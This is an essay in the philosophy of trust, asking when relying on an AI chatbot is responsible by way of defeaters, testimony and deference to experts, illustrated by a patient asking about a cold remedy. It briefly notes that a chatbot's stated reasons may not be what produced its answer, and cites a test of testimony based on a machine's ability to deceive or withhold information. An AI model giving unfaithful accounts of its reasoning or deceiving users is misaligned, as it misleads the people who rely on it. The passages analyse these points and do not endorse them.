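# When trust in AI is responsible: sensitivity to defeaters at the level of the task, the domain and the system

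## The basic ideas of trust, reliance and defeat

In epistemology, a *defeater* is a consideration that removes or weakens a person's justification for believing something or for trusting a source. Philosophers developed the idea for perception, inductive reasoning and what people tell one another. It applies equally to artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, which many people now consult on medical, legal and practical questions. On one proposal, a person trusts such a system responsibly only if the trust would weaken when a defeater appeared. The defeater may concern a single answer, a subject the system handles badly, or the system as a whole together with the company that runs it.

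Helen takes tablets for high blood pressure and has caught a cold. She asks a pharmacist whether a particular cold remedy is safe with her tablets. The pharmacist says it is, and Helen buys the remedy and takes it. In a second version of the case, she types the question into a chatbot at home, gets the same answer in nearly the same words, and takes the remedy. In both versions she acts on an answer she has not checked, and a wrong answer could harm her.

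### Reliance and trust

In both versions Helen *relies* on her source. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process to do something means acting on the supposition that it will do it. In this sense, people rely on tides and microwave doors as well as on ticket sellers. The supposition need not be a belief. Helen could doubt the pharmacist and still act on the answer because the shop is about to close and she has nobody else to ask.

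Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out the main candidates. For Annette Baier, it is goodwill. Helen trusts the pharmacist if she relies on her to answer well out of goodwill rather than, say, fear of a lawsuit. For Katherine Hawley, it is a commitment, whatever the motive. Her example is a colleague who misjudges quantities, always brings too much lunch to work and lets you eat what is left. You can rely on the leftovers, but the colleague has promised you nothing, so you have no ground for feeling betrayed when there are none. You would have a ground if the two of you had arranged to eat together. A pharmacist who answers questions across a counter has plausibly made such a commitment, whatever she feels about her customers.

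Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that the other party will do what they are relied on to do. In affective trust, the truster also believes that the other party ought to do it, and expects them to do it for that reason. Another account treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, which we can take toward ropes and calendars as well as people.

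All of these proposals have trouble with some cases. For instance, Ferrario cites Richard Holton's counterexample to Baier, a confidence trickster who relies on his victim's goodwill but plainly does not trust the victim.

Trust also varies in what it covers. Helen may trust the pharmacist to answer a question about cold remedies without trusting her to choose a mortgage, or she may simply trust the pharmacist. Philosophers call the first *three-place* trust (A trusts B to do X) and the second *two-place* trust (A trusts B), and most treat three-place trust as more basic. It helps to distinguish three levels of trust in a chatbot. Helen can trust a particular answer (the task level), the chatbot's answers about medicines (the domain level), or the chatbot in general along with the people who run it (the system level).

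### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers hold that chatbots are the wrong sort of thing to trust. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her wording allows for trust in artificial agents, but Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI systems do not qualify. On Ryan's account of trust between people, the truster has confidence in the other party, believes the other competent, is vulnerable to what the other does, may feel betrayed, and credits the other with a suitable motive, either goodwill or a sense of what the relationship demands. AI systems can meet the first three conditions, but Ryan argues that they fail the last two because they have no emotions and cannot be held responsible for what they do. A theory of trust that requires only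 the first three describes reliance. Ryan also has a practical worry that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. The paper concerns systems built for limited tasks, but its argument does not depend on how many tasks a system can perform.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. This definition can apply to machines because anything with a function is subject to norms. A heart should pump blood at a certain rate, and a satnav should give an accurate route. On this view, an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to fulfil its function in the way its designers intended.

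J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup objected that a video recommender might perfectly fulfil its function of keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a system is trustworthy for keeping people watching, and see nothing wrong with that. On their view, Helen can't conclude that a chatbot is trustworthy about medicines just because it is trustworthy at producing agreeable replies.

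Much of this dispute is about betrayal. If trust always carries the risk of betrayal, and a chatbot cannot betray anyone, then nobody trusts a chatbot. Kelp and Simion reply that Hawley's lunch case really distinguishes predicting something from being entitled to expect it, and that norms for how a machine should work can supply the entitlement. They add that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-kept car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, which betrayal theorists have to explain away. Baier's own wording was milder than later writers' use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises most of the literature for ignoring "let down". If being let down is enough, the pharmacist and the chatbot differ less, since it is much less odd to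 feel let down by a machine than betrayed by one.

Ferrario sees no end to the dispute, but we can assess Helen's case without settling it. She has to decide whether to act on the chatbot's answer, and she can decide well or badly. Someone who agrees with Ryan can call this a question about justified reliance, and a leaflet that contradicts the chatbot would matter just as much.

### Trusting well and being lucky

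McLeod (2020), in *Notes to Trust*, distinguishes how to trust at all from how to trust well, "in a justified way". Trusting well also differs from having one's trust turn out well. Suppose that Helen's chatbot answers yes to every question about combining medicines, and that she believed it because she liked its manner. The remedy happens to be harmless with her tablets. Her trust turned out well, since the answer was true and she came to no harm, but it was not justified. Epistemologists compare such cases to reading the right time from a stopped clock. Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, uses this example for a belief that could easily have been false.

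*Responsible* trust is trust that the truster holds in a justified way, whether or not it turns out well. Kelp and Simion imagine an impeccably trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with fake evidence of dishonesty. Nobody in that environment would be justified in trusting her, although trusting her would go well. A customer may also have every reason to trust a competent pharmacist on the one afternoon when she makes a mistake.

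### What a defeater does

H. L. A. Hart brought the term "defeasible" from law into philosophy in 1948. Roderick Chisholm introduced it to epistemology in 1957, and John Pollock then built the theory from which most later writers start. Pollock explains in *Defeasible Reasoning* that good reasons often fall short of proof. If a wall looks grey, it is reasonable to believe that it is grey, though it may be a white wall in dim light. Helen's reason is of the same sort, because the remedy may be unsafe even though a pharmacist called it safe.

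Write E for the pharmacist's answer and p for the proposition that the remedy is safe with Helen's tablets. Pollock's definition, as Mona Simion, in *Defeat*, states it, then runs as follows. D is a defeater of the support that E gives to p, for Helen, if and only if

1. E is a reason for Helen to believe p, and
2. E together with D is not a reason for Helen to believe p.

Helen still correctly believes E, that the pharmacist gave that answer, but she can no longer infer from it that the remedy is safe. Pollock treats this as the mark of defeasible reasoning, because nobody can give up the conclusion of a deductive argument and keep all its premises.

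A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that p is false. For example, Helen might open the box and find a leaflet that warns against taking the remedy with blood-pressure tablets. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that E supports p, but not a reason to think that p is false. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable acquaintance then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right about swans, but his report no longer supports the claim. Helen gets an undercutting defeater if she realises that the pharmacist misheard the name of her tablets. In the chatbot version, she gets one from a notice that the system often confuses medicines with similar names. This notice weakens every answer the chatbot gives about medicines, whereas the leaflet counts against only one.

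Pollock's definition is all or nothing: with D added, E either is a reason or is not. Simion counts this as a gap, because many defeaters only weaken a justification, and she works with probabilities instead. A defeater lowers the probability of p on the person's evidence:

Pr(p | E & D) < Pr(p | E)

Suppose Helen gave p a probability of 0.7 before she asked, and the pharmacist's answer raised it to 0.97. The leaflet might lower it to 0.1. Learning that the pharmacist misheard her should return it to about 0.7, because the discovery removes the support the answer gave and provides no other evidence about p. In *Defeatism Defeated*, Baker-Hytch and Benton write this standard account of full undercutting as Pr(p | E & D) ≈ Pr(p), then argue against it.

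Defeaters can themselves be defeated. Suppose Helen shows the leaflet to the pharmacist, who explains that it predates a recipe change that removed the ingredient behind the warning. In Pollock's terms, this explanation reinstates the pharmacist's first answer, which now supports p again. The chatbot's notice could be defeated in the same way if it described a version that the company has since replaced. Two reports can also defeat each other. Pollock imagines two equally reliable people who come in from outdoors, one saying that it is raining and the other that it isn't. The sensible course is then to form no belief about the weather. Helen would be in the same position if two equally good pharmacists gave her opposite answers.

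Defeaters can also be psychological or normative. A *psychological* defeater is one that the truster has in mind, such as the leaflet once Helen has read it. A *normative* defeater is one that the truster should have in mind but doesn't, such as the same leaflet in a box that Helen never bothered to look into.

Suppose that Helen comes to feel, for no reason, that the chatbot means her harm. Jennifer Lackey and Alvin Plantinga hold that such a belief can act as a psychological defeater even when nothing supports it. Simion distinguishes losing a belief from losing the justification for it. Helen's suspicion may make her stop believing the chatbot's answer, but it does not reduce her justification for believing it. Graf (2025) agrees in *The No Defeater Clause*, arguing that when a groundless belief clashes with a well-supported one, we should drop the groundless one. This seems right, and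 it matters for any demand that users respond to defeaters, because a user who backs away from a chatbot at every passing unease is not responding to defeaters.

### Defeaters the truster has not noticed

Epistemologists disagree more deeply about normative defeaters. Graf gives the example of an unopened letter containing the news that a friend has left town. If the letter is on my desk, I could have read it and should have. If it is on a colleague's desk, I could perhaps have read it but had no duty to. If it is still at the post office, I could not have read it. Warnings about a chatbot also vary in how accessible they are. A warning may appear above the window in which Helen types, on a help page she would have to look for, or in a test report that never leaves the company.

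*Internalists* hold that a person's justification depends only on what is within her own perspective. In Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's version, which Graf discusses, a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. On this view, Helen's trust stays justified in all three situations, even with the notice just above her question. The standard challenge is Hilary Kornblith's case of a young physicist so eager for praise that he does not even hear a colleague's devastating objection. Conee and Feldman reply that failures of this kind are moral or professional. Graf answers that the physicist's habit also determines what evidence he ends up with and how reliably he forms beliefs, which are epistemic matters. Internalism has the awkward result that Helen's justification is safer the less she reads. An internalist can soften this by pointing out that most adults have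 already heard that chatbots make mistakes, so Helen has some of the defeating evidence whether she looks or not.

On Simion's account, a defeater is a fact that a person is in a position to know and that lowers the probability of the belief on her evidence. She is in a position to know a fact if her capacities could easily take it in as things stand. The relevant limits are those of her kind and situation, not her personal blind spots. Simion's example is a scientist who stops listening whenever a woman talks about science, and so misses a colleague's proof that his experiment was flawed. His prejudice does not excuse him, and he loses his justification. Being in a position to *come* to know something is a much weaker condition. A person can come to know what is happening next door by walking over, but she is not in a position to know it while a wall blocks her view.

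By this test, the notice above the chat window defeats Helen's trust even if she overlooked it. The company's private test report does not defeat it, and the help page probably does not either, because she would have to go and look for it.

On Simion's view, whether evidence defeats a belief can depend on the believer's job. She compares a doctor near retirement, who still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because he stopped reading the journals, with a layman, Gerry, who heard the same thing from a doctor years ago. The discovery that bacteria cause ulcers defeats the doctor's belief but not Gerry's, because keeping up with medicine is part of being a doctor. A pharmacist who asked the same chatbot Helen's question at work could therefore lose her justification because of a help page that Helen was free to ignore.

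The weak spot in Simion's account is the word "easily". She grants that the account has to settle which type of knower is relevant, but thinks this difficulty is mild. It looks less mild for facts on a screen, because it is hard to say how small the print can be, or how many clicks away a fact can be, before "easily" no longer applies.

Goldberg instead explains the doctor's case by what others may legitimately expect of someone in his role. Simion objects that expectations can themselves be bad, and imagines a society where it is normal practice not to believe women or black people. Goldberg's view has a simpler problem in Helen's case, because there is probably no settled expectation yet about what a chatbot user should read first.

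Other accounts explain defeat by what the person would do. John Greco, for example, ties it to a disposition to give up the belief when one acquires the defeating belief. Simion replies that someone too stubborn ever to change her mind would then have no defeaters, which cannot be correct. Likewise, if Helen were so devoted to her chatbot that no warning could move her, the warnings would still count against it. A defeater can therefore exist even if the user would not respond to it, and sensitivity to defeaters concerns whether she would respond.

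Graf draws attention to how carefully a person has inquired. One of his characters believes the myth that we taste sweetness mostly with the tip of the tongue. He learned it at school and checks it in his old biology book, though a quick search online would have corrected him. Another character believes something she read in an unreliable tabloid without considering its quality, but the one columnist she read happens to be excellent. Graf judges the first belief better, even though the columnist's excellence makes up for the tabloid's unreliability, because she overlooked both facts. Helen would resemble the tabloid reader if she never looked for warnings about the chatbot. Suppose there was a warning notice, but it was out of date, so the chatbot deserved her trust after all. She knew neither that the notice existed nor that it was out of date, and it was luck that the second fact cancelled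 the first.

A last group doubts that defeaters destroy knowledge. Lasonen Aarnio describes Suzy, who sees a red object in normal light and knows that it is red. A trustworthy authority then falsely tells her that red lamps are shining on it, but Suzy goes on believing that it is red. Most epistemologists say that she no longer knows this. Lasonen Aarnio argues that if knowledge is belief that could not easily have been false, Suzy still knows, because her eyesight and the light are as good as they were. Suzy is nevertheless unreasonable, because a policy of holding on to beliefs in the face of such evidence will do badly across the normal run of cases.

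Baker-Hytch and Benton reach the same verdict from the rule that one should believe only what one knows. Anyone who tries to follow this rule must also stop believing whatever she comes to think she does not know, just as a driver who must stop at red lights must stop when she thinks the light is red. Someone who keeps a belief despite accepting a defeater breaks this second rule, but she may still have the knowledge. Baker-Hytch and Benton also object to explaining defeat in terms of probability. If Helen knows p, that the remedy is safe, and her evidence includes what she knows, then p has probability 1 on her evidence and adding D cannot lower it. A defender of the probability account can restrict evidence to appearances, such as its seeming to Helen that the remedy is safe. But then, they argue, it is hard to see how she could have gained knowledge from that evidence.

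On this view, the unread notice has little effect on what Helen knows. If the notice is false and she knew that the remedy was safe, she still knows it. If it is true, and the chatbot does mix up the names of medicines, she never knew, because her belief could easily have been false. She does not break Baker-Hytch and Benton's second rule either, since it never occurred to her that she might not know. She does worse by Lasonen Aarnio's standard, because a habit of never checking any source for warnings is a poor policy for someone who wants true beliefs, even when the chatbot is right.

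## How people responsibly trust other people's word and expertise

Helen believed the pharmacist without first checking whether pharmacists are honest or well trained. Philosophers call the pharmacist's answer *testimony*, their word for anything one person tells another as true, in or out of court. They disagree about what a hearer must have or do before she may believe it.

*Reductionists* hold that Helen needs positive reasons, drawn from ordinary observation and inference, to think this speaker is sincere and competent. *Anti-reductionists* hold that she may believe what people tell her unless she has a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts David Hume and Elizabeth Fricker among the reductionists, and Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge among the anti-reductionists.

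### Believing people by default

In 1993, Burge stated the default as his Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept anything that he understands and that someone presents to him as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge calls this permission an *entitlement*. Herbert (2025) explains in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* that an entitlement supports a belief even if the believer could not say what the entitlement is, much as people may rely on their eyesight without a theory of vision. Burge argues that people have this entitlement because an intelligible message that someone presents as true is a sign of a rational source.

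Coady's book *Testimony*, which Fricker (1995) reviewed at length in *Critical notice*, is the best-known attack on reductionism. One of his arguments, according to Goldman (2001) in *Experts*, is that nobody has observed enough at first hand to infer that testimony is reliable. Helen, for instance, learned from other people most of what she knows about how pharmacists train. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists another argument, which draws on Donald Davidson's view that we can interpret speakers only by assuming that most of what they say is true. If Davidson is right, testimony that we can understand must be mostly true.

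Goldman has some doubts about the argument from lack of evidence. A small child usually sees what an adult is talking about, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and sees that the adult sees it too. She may therefore collect quite good evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the default right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She agrees that there is no hope of showing from one's own observations that testimony in general is reliable, but says that nobody needs to show it. Helen needs only a *local* reduction, which is evidence that this pharmacist is trustworthy about this remedy. Fricker's first approximation of trustworthiness is that if the pharmacist were to say that the remedy is safe, it would be safe. Helen can have grounds for believing this without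 already knowing that the remedy is safe, such as a licence on the wall or the pharmacist's good answers on earlier visits.

Both accounts allow for defeaters. In an example of Goldman's, you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. On both accounts you should then stop believing him, though a reductionist will say this is because you have lost your reason for thinking him competent, and an anti-reductionist will say it is because a defeater has cancelled your entitlement to believe him.

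Jennifer Lackey holds a hybrid view, which requires more of the hearer than anti-reductionism does and less than reductionism does. She also requires the speaker's statement to be reliable, whether or not the speaker believes it. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) gives the example of a creationist teacher who reliably tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it. If the pupils can learn from her, then people can learn from a source that does not believe what it says, and Helen does not need to settle whether a chatbot believes anything.

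### How hard a hearer must look for defeaters

Burge and Fricker disagree about what Helen must do about defeaters she has not come across. Burge wrote in 1997 that a hearer need not rule out defeaters in advance, and that she loses her entitlement only when stronger reasons are available to her. Herbert takes "available" reasons to be those the hearer has and can access. Fricker says that "the hearer must always be monitoring the speaker critically". Fricker means that Helen would notice and respond to signs of untrustworthiness if there were any, not that she should interrogate the pharmacist.

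Sanford Goldberg illustrates the difference with Polyanna, who never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. Suppose Erika tells her something and there is no defeater. On Burge's principle, Polyanna is entitled to believe Erika. Goldberg and Fricker deny that she gains knowledge, because she would have believed Erika just as readily if there had been excellent reasons to doubt her. Goldberg says she lacks "counterfactual sensitivity" to defeaters.

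The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Goldberg as an anti-reductionist, so a person can accept trust as the default and still require sensitivity to defeaters. A listener doesn't have to collect evidence about every speaker beforehand, but she must be someone who would react if evidence against the speaker turned up.

This sensitivity need not take much effort. Goldberg suggests that an unconscious process compares what we hear with what we already believe and draws our attention to clashes. Dan Sperber and colleagues call a related set of mechanisms "epistemic vigilance", and Peter Graham speaks of filters. Such background monitoring also avoids a problem with checking up on people. Annette Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, and then secretly follows the car, no longer seems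 to trust the friend. Helen is not checking up on the pharmacist in this way if she would merely notice that the pharmacist was reading the wrong label.

It is less clear that monitoring makes people's beliefs more accurate. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, drew on psychological research into how well people detect lies and concluded that monitoring does about as well as blind trust. Herbert adds that social norms make true testimony far more common than false, so a hearer who accepts everything will mostly form true beliefs. If they are right, anyone who values monitoring only because it makes beliefs reliable must concede that it is redundant, and those who still want to require it must find some other merit in it.

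This argument is limited because the research concerns lies, and many speakers are wrong without lying. The man in the blindfold, for example, may sincerely believe that he can recognise cars by their sound. Another limit is that Herbert's premise about social norms applies to human speakers, so showing that a chatbot's statements are mostly true would take a separate argument.

A simple model from Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, helps to show when monitoring pays. Let *a* be the share of a source's statements that are true. Let *b* be the probability that the hearer sorts a statement correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a statement she believes is true is then

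Pr(true | believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

In Iizuka's example, a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and a user correctly sorts its true answers from its false ones 90% of the time. About 93% of the answers she accepts are true. If a pharmacist is right 95% of the time and a customer sorts correctly only 60% of the time, monitoring raises the accuracy of the customer's beliefs from 95% to about 97%, but she rejects 38 true answers out of every hundred she hears. Herbert has a good case here, since weak monitoring of an excellent source loses far more true beliefs than it prevents false ones. A chatbot may be excellent on one subject and mediocre on another, so Helen can't decide for all subjects at once whether monitoring it is worth the trouble.

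### Choosing between experts

Suppose a second pharmacist tells Helen that the remedy is not safe with her tablets. Goldman points out that a default right to believe people no longer helps her, because she cannot be entitled to believe both pharmacists. She can't judge the chemistry herself either. John Hardwig concluded from cases like this that a layperson's reliance on experts is at least partly blind. Goldman thinks novices can do better, and he lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

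A novice often can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true or how well they support the conclusion. But if she sees that one pharmacist has an answer to every point another makes, and the other has no answers in return, she has some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman gives less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can reply that way without knowing the subject.

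It seems natural to side with the majority, but agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to what the guru said. He demonstrates the point with probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that the remedy is unsafe, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both assert H. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

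Pr(X and Y assert H | H) / Pr(X and Y assert H | not H)

which equals

[Pr(X asserts H | H) / Pr(X asserts H | not H)] × [Pr(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H) / Pr(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H)]

The factor after the multiplication sign is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this factor is 1, and Y adds nothing. Suppose that each pharmacist is right 80% of the time and that Helen starts with even odds. After hearing only X, she should be 80% confident. Hearing Y say the same should raise her confidence to about 94% if Y reached that view independently, but leave it at 80% if Y is merely repeating X.

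A second expert can add support for a claim even if she doesn't work independently of the first. She might listen to the first expert's reasons, think of defeaters he overlooked, and find that none of them holds up. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often learn from the same third parties.

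Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. An examiner who certifies a pharmacist confirms that she has mastered the methods and facts the examiner regards as basic. If a whole profession shares a mistake, its certificates do not protect against it.

Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since interests can also distort sincere opinions. Cases are difficult when a bias has spread through a whole field, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

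Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, but Helen seems unable to judge a pharmacist's record if she can't tell which answers about medicines are correct. He replies that a novice may easily answer a question later that she can't answer now. Very few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, an untrained person can see that a repaired air conditioner works, even if she couldn't have said beforehand what would fix it. Goldman admits that novices can seldom look up the records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses.

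All five kinds of evidence can count for or against an expert, so someone who follows Goldman's advice looks for defeaters as she chooses whom to believe. But his advice does not settle what she should do with her own opinions once she has chosen.

### Whether an expert's view should replace one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that when an expert who is an authority for Helen believes p, that fact should replace Helen's own reasons for and against p, rather than being added to them. Zagzebski calls this *preemption* and adapts it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Someone is an authority for Helen if Helen judges, using her faculties as well as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski also holds that Helen's reason does not depend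 on what the authority happens to believe, so if the authority had believed q instead of p, Helen would have had reason to believe q (*Epistemic Authority*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose the pharmacist is right more often than Helen, and Helen forms her own view first and then gives the pharmacist's view some extra weight. She is wrong as often as the pharmacist when they end up agreeing, and more often than the pharmacist when they don't. Raz concludes that she can match the pharmacist's record only by always following the pharmacist.

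Zagzebski supports this with guessing experiments, which Lackey describes. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Arnon Keren objects that people can suspend judgement as well as believe or disbelieve a claim. When Helen and the pharmacist disagree, Helen could suspend judgement and so avoid the worst outcome, which is believing something false. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so Helen will still do best if she believes when the authority believes and suspends judgement when the authority does.

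Lackey objects that if the pharmacist's word preempts everything else Helen knows, she has no basis for recognizing when advice is absurd. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She assumes you will be surer that this is too many than that the physician is a good guide to your health, so the advice defeats the physician's authority. But as long as you regard the physician as a better guide than you are, the physician's word preempts your own judgment.

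Lackey finds this inadequate. Cult members often keep believing in their leaders however outrageous the teaching, and on Zagzebski's account this may be rational. Also, 4,000 pills seems too many only when you compare the advice with what else you know about pills, and Lackey says that comparison "just sounds like weighing". She concludes that preemption would make beliefs immune to defeaters.

That conclusion is too strong. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, explains that Helen does not ignore the reasons she sets aside. They cannot bear on the question the authority has answered, but they can still support other beliefs, such as the belief that the physician is no longer a good guide. Zagzebski also allows for smaller failures. A church member may decide that the church is no more likely than she is to be right about one teaching. If she decides this often, her confidence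 in the church as a whole will weaken.

Lackey's objection is stronger when the error is evident but not outrageous. Suppose the pharmacist says the remedy contains no decongestant, but the box in Helen's hand lists one. Helen can conclude that this answer is wrong without concluding that the pharmacist is a poor guide to medicines. Zagzebski could reply that the pharmacist's authority does not extend to what Helen can read on the box for herself. This gives the right result, but Helen can find the limits of that authority only by comparing the pharmacist's answer with what she can see, and preemption was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

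Lackey also objects to the argument from track records. Helen would do at least as well by giving the expert's word enough weight to always prevail, without replacing any reasons. She would do even better by following the expert except when she knew the expert was wrong.

Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises a problem about cases in which the novice and the authority already agree. If Helen had good reasons of her own to think the remedy safe, it seems perverse for her to stop basing her belief on them because an expert has confirmed it.

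The alternative is a *total evidence* view, which treats an expert's opinion as one of a person's many reasons, though often by far the weightiest. Lackey describes such an expert as an adviser. Jurors, for instance, hear experts from both sides and weigh what they say alongside the other evidence. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on what a competent colleague told her in a hurried conversation. The diagnosis is correct, but she could not explain or defend it, and Lackey thinks an expert should not flatly assert something on that basis.

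Lackey acknowledges that weighing another person's judgement against one's own can lead to worse conclusions. Someone who knows that he is bad at recognising sexist remarks, and has a colleague who is good at it, may do worse if he weighs the colleague's judgement against his own, because the beliefs he would use to do so may themselves be sexist. A hearer who can't weigh well is better off deferring, but the total evidence view can recommend this only if he knows that he weighs badly.

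### Deferring to an AI system

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines. Lange argues that an AI system can be an epistemic authority if it is in a far better position than its user on some subject, and asks whether its output should then replace the user's own reasons. The argument from track records seems especially strong for AI, because some systems are more accurate than human experts.

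Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI because he thinks the usual objections to it become more serious. Users who know a system's record may assume it has already taken their reasons into account when it hasn't. Algorithms can also shape what people see, so a user may find it harder to notice that she is in a corrupted environment than a cult member would. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning for an opaque diagnosis gets no other reasoning to replace it.

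His alternative is that the user should treat the output as a contribution to her evidence. In practice, she defers to the system unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the subject on which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

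Each condition describes a defeater. Helen is most likely to meet the last one. A chatbot that answers from what she typed cannot take into account a third medicine she forgot to mention. Lange's remedy is for her to ask again with the missing information, or to weigh that information against the answer herself.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but following the rule requires very little weighing of evidence. The rule is closer to Lackey's policy of following an expert except in specified circumstances, and a preemptionist who made the same exceptions would give users almost the same advice. Lange and the preemptionist would still disagree about weak contrary evidence. Lange's view, by definition, gives such evidence some weight, yet users who follow the rule defer until the evidence is strong enough to meet one of the conditions.

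The condition about validation is also hard for Helen to apply. A system for reading X-rays has a well-defined job, and clinical trials can test whether it does that job. People ask a general chatbot about all kinds of subjects, and Helen may not know which of them it has been tested on. If she counts every subject without a known test as a mismatch, she will hardly ever defer, but if she doesn't, the condition protects her very little. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his standard, which requires accuracy, continuing checks and ways for users to detect defeaters. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close.

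### The chatbot and the pharmacist compared

Helen knows a lot about how people go wrong. For example, a pharmacist may mishear her, be tired at the end of a shift, or earn more from one brand than from another. She has no comparable knowledge of chatbots, but she can learn their quirks instead. Iizuka found that ChatGPT, when asked to translate philosophy into Japanese, often translated "defeat" with words for losing a contest or a lawsuit. Such services also sometimes reversed the meaning of sentences with complicated negations. Users can ask a chatbot the same thing repeatedly with small changes, which would be rude to do to a pharmacist, and millions of them can share what they find. But what they learn can go out of date, because a company can replace a chatbot overnight, and Iizuka was describing the systems of 2023.

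The chatbot does better on motives in one respect because, as Lange notes, an AI system does not get tired and is not under social or economic pressure. But the company that builds it has commercial interests and decides how to train it. The cancer-drug study gives some reason to worry about this, since the sponsors there seem to have influenced conclusions that other people wrote.

AI systems show few visible signs of doubt, though Lange goes too far in saying that they show neither hesitation nor self-doubt, since current chatbots often say they are unsure. A written hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Iizuka points out that we do not know whether AI systems signal falsehood as well as people do, or whether we could read the signals if they did. Helen may not lose much without such signals if Michaelian is right that people gain little from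 watching for signs of lying. She should also give no weight to a chatbot's speed and smoothness. Goldman distrusted these qualities in human experts, and a chatbot writes just as smoothly about subjects it gets wrong. It will answer as many follow-up questions as she likes, which Matilda could not do, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Paul Faulkner argues that hearers want the truth, whereas speakers mainly want to be believed, so speakers need a reason to be truthful. Reputation gives many speakers that reason, because being caught lying harms them later. People also tell the truth to strangers they will never meet again, which Graham explains by saying that they have internalised norms of truthfulness. A chatbot has no social standing or professional licence to lose, so the pressure falls instead on the company, which can lose customers or face legal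 action. That pressure may improve the product over time, but it is much less direct than a pharmacist's concern about the customer in front of her.

Goldman thought track records were the most valuable kind of evidence, but seldom within a novice's reach. They are much easier to obtain for a chatbot than for a pharmacist. A pharmacist's past answers are scattered among her customers, most of whom never found out whether she was right. Testers can put thousands of questions with known answers to a single version of a chatbot and publish the results. Helen still has to find the results, and they have to cover the kind of question she is asking.

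Helen can get second opinions in a minute by putting her question to three chatbots. But companies train their systems on much of the same public text, and on Goldman's analysis, the chatbots' agreement adds nothing if they would have agreed whether or not the answer was true. Asking the same chatbot again is worse, although a different answer would be a reason for doubt. A pharmacist who relies on her own training is a better check, but if the pharmacist looks up the answer on the same chatbot, Helen gains much less than she thinks.

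### Testimony or instrument reading

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's output is testimony or should be treated like a thermometer reading. Some require a testifier to have beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what she says. Iizuka reports that Lackey and Fricker have both concluded on such grounds that machines cannot testify. Billy Wheeler proposes a different test, the ability to deceive or withhold information as the situation requires, and thinks some machines pass it.

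If the output is testimony, Helen may have a default entitlement to believe it, depending on what justifies the default. Graham grounds it in social norms of truth-telling, which govern people. Burge grounds it in the rationality of the source, so he would have to decide whether fluent text is still a sign of rationality when a machine produces it. J. Adam Carter is willing to extend anti-reductionism, the view that hearers have this default entitlement, to ChatGPT because he thinks users can filter out its false statements.

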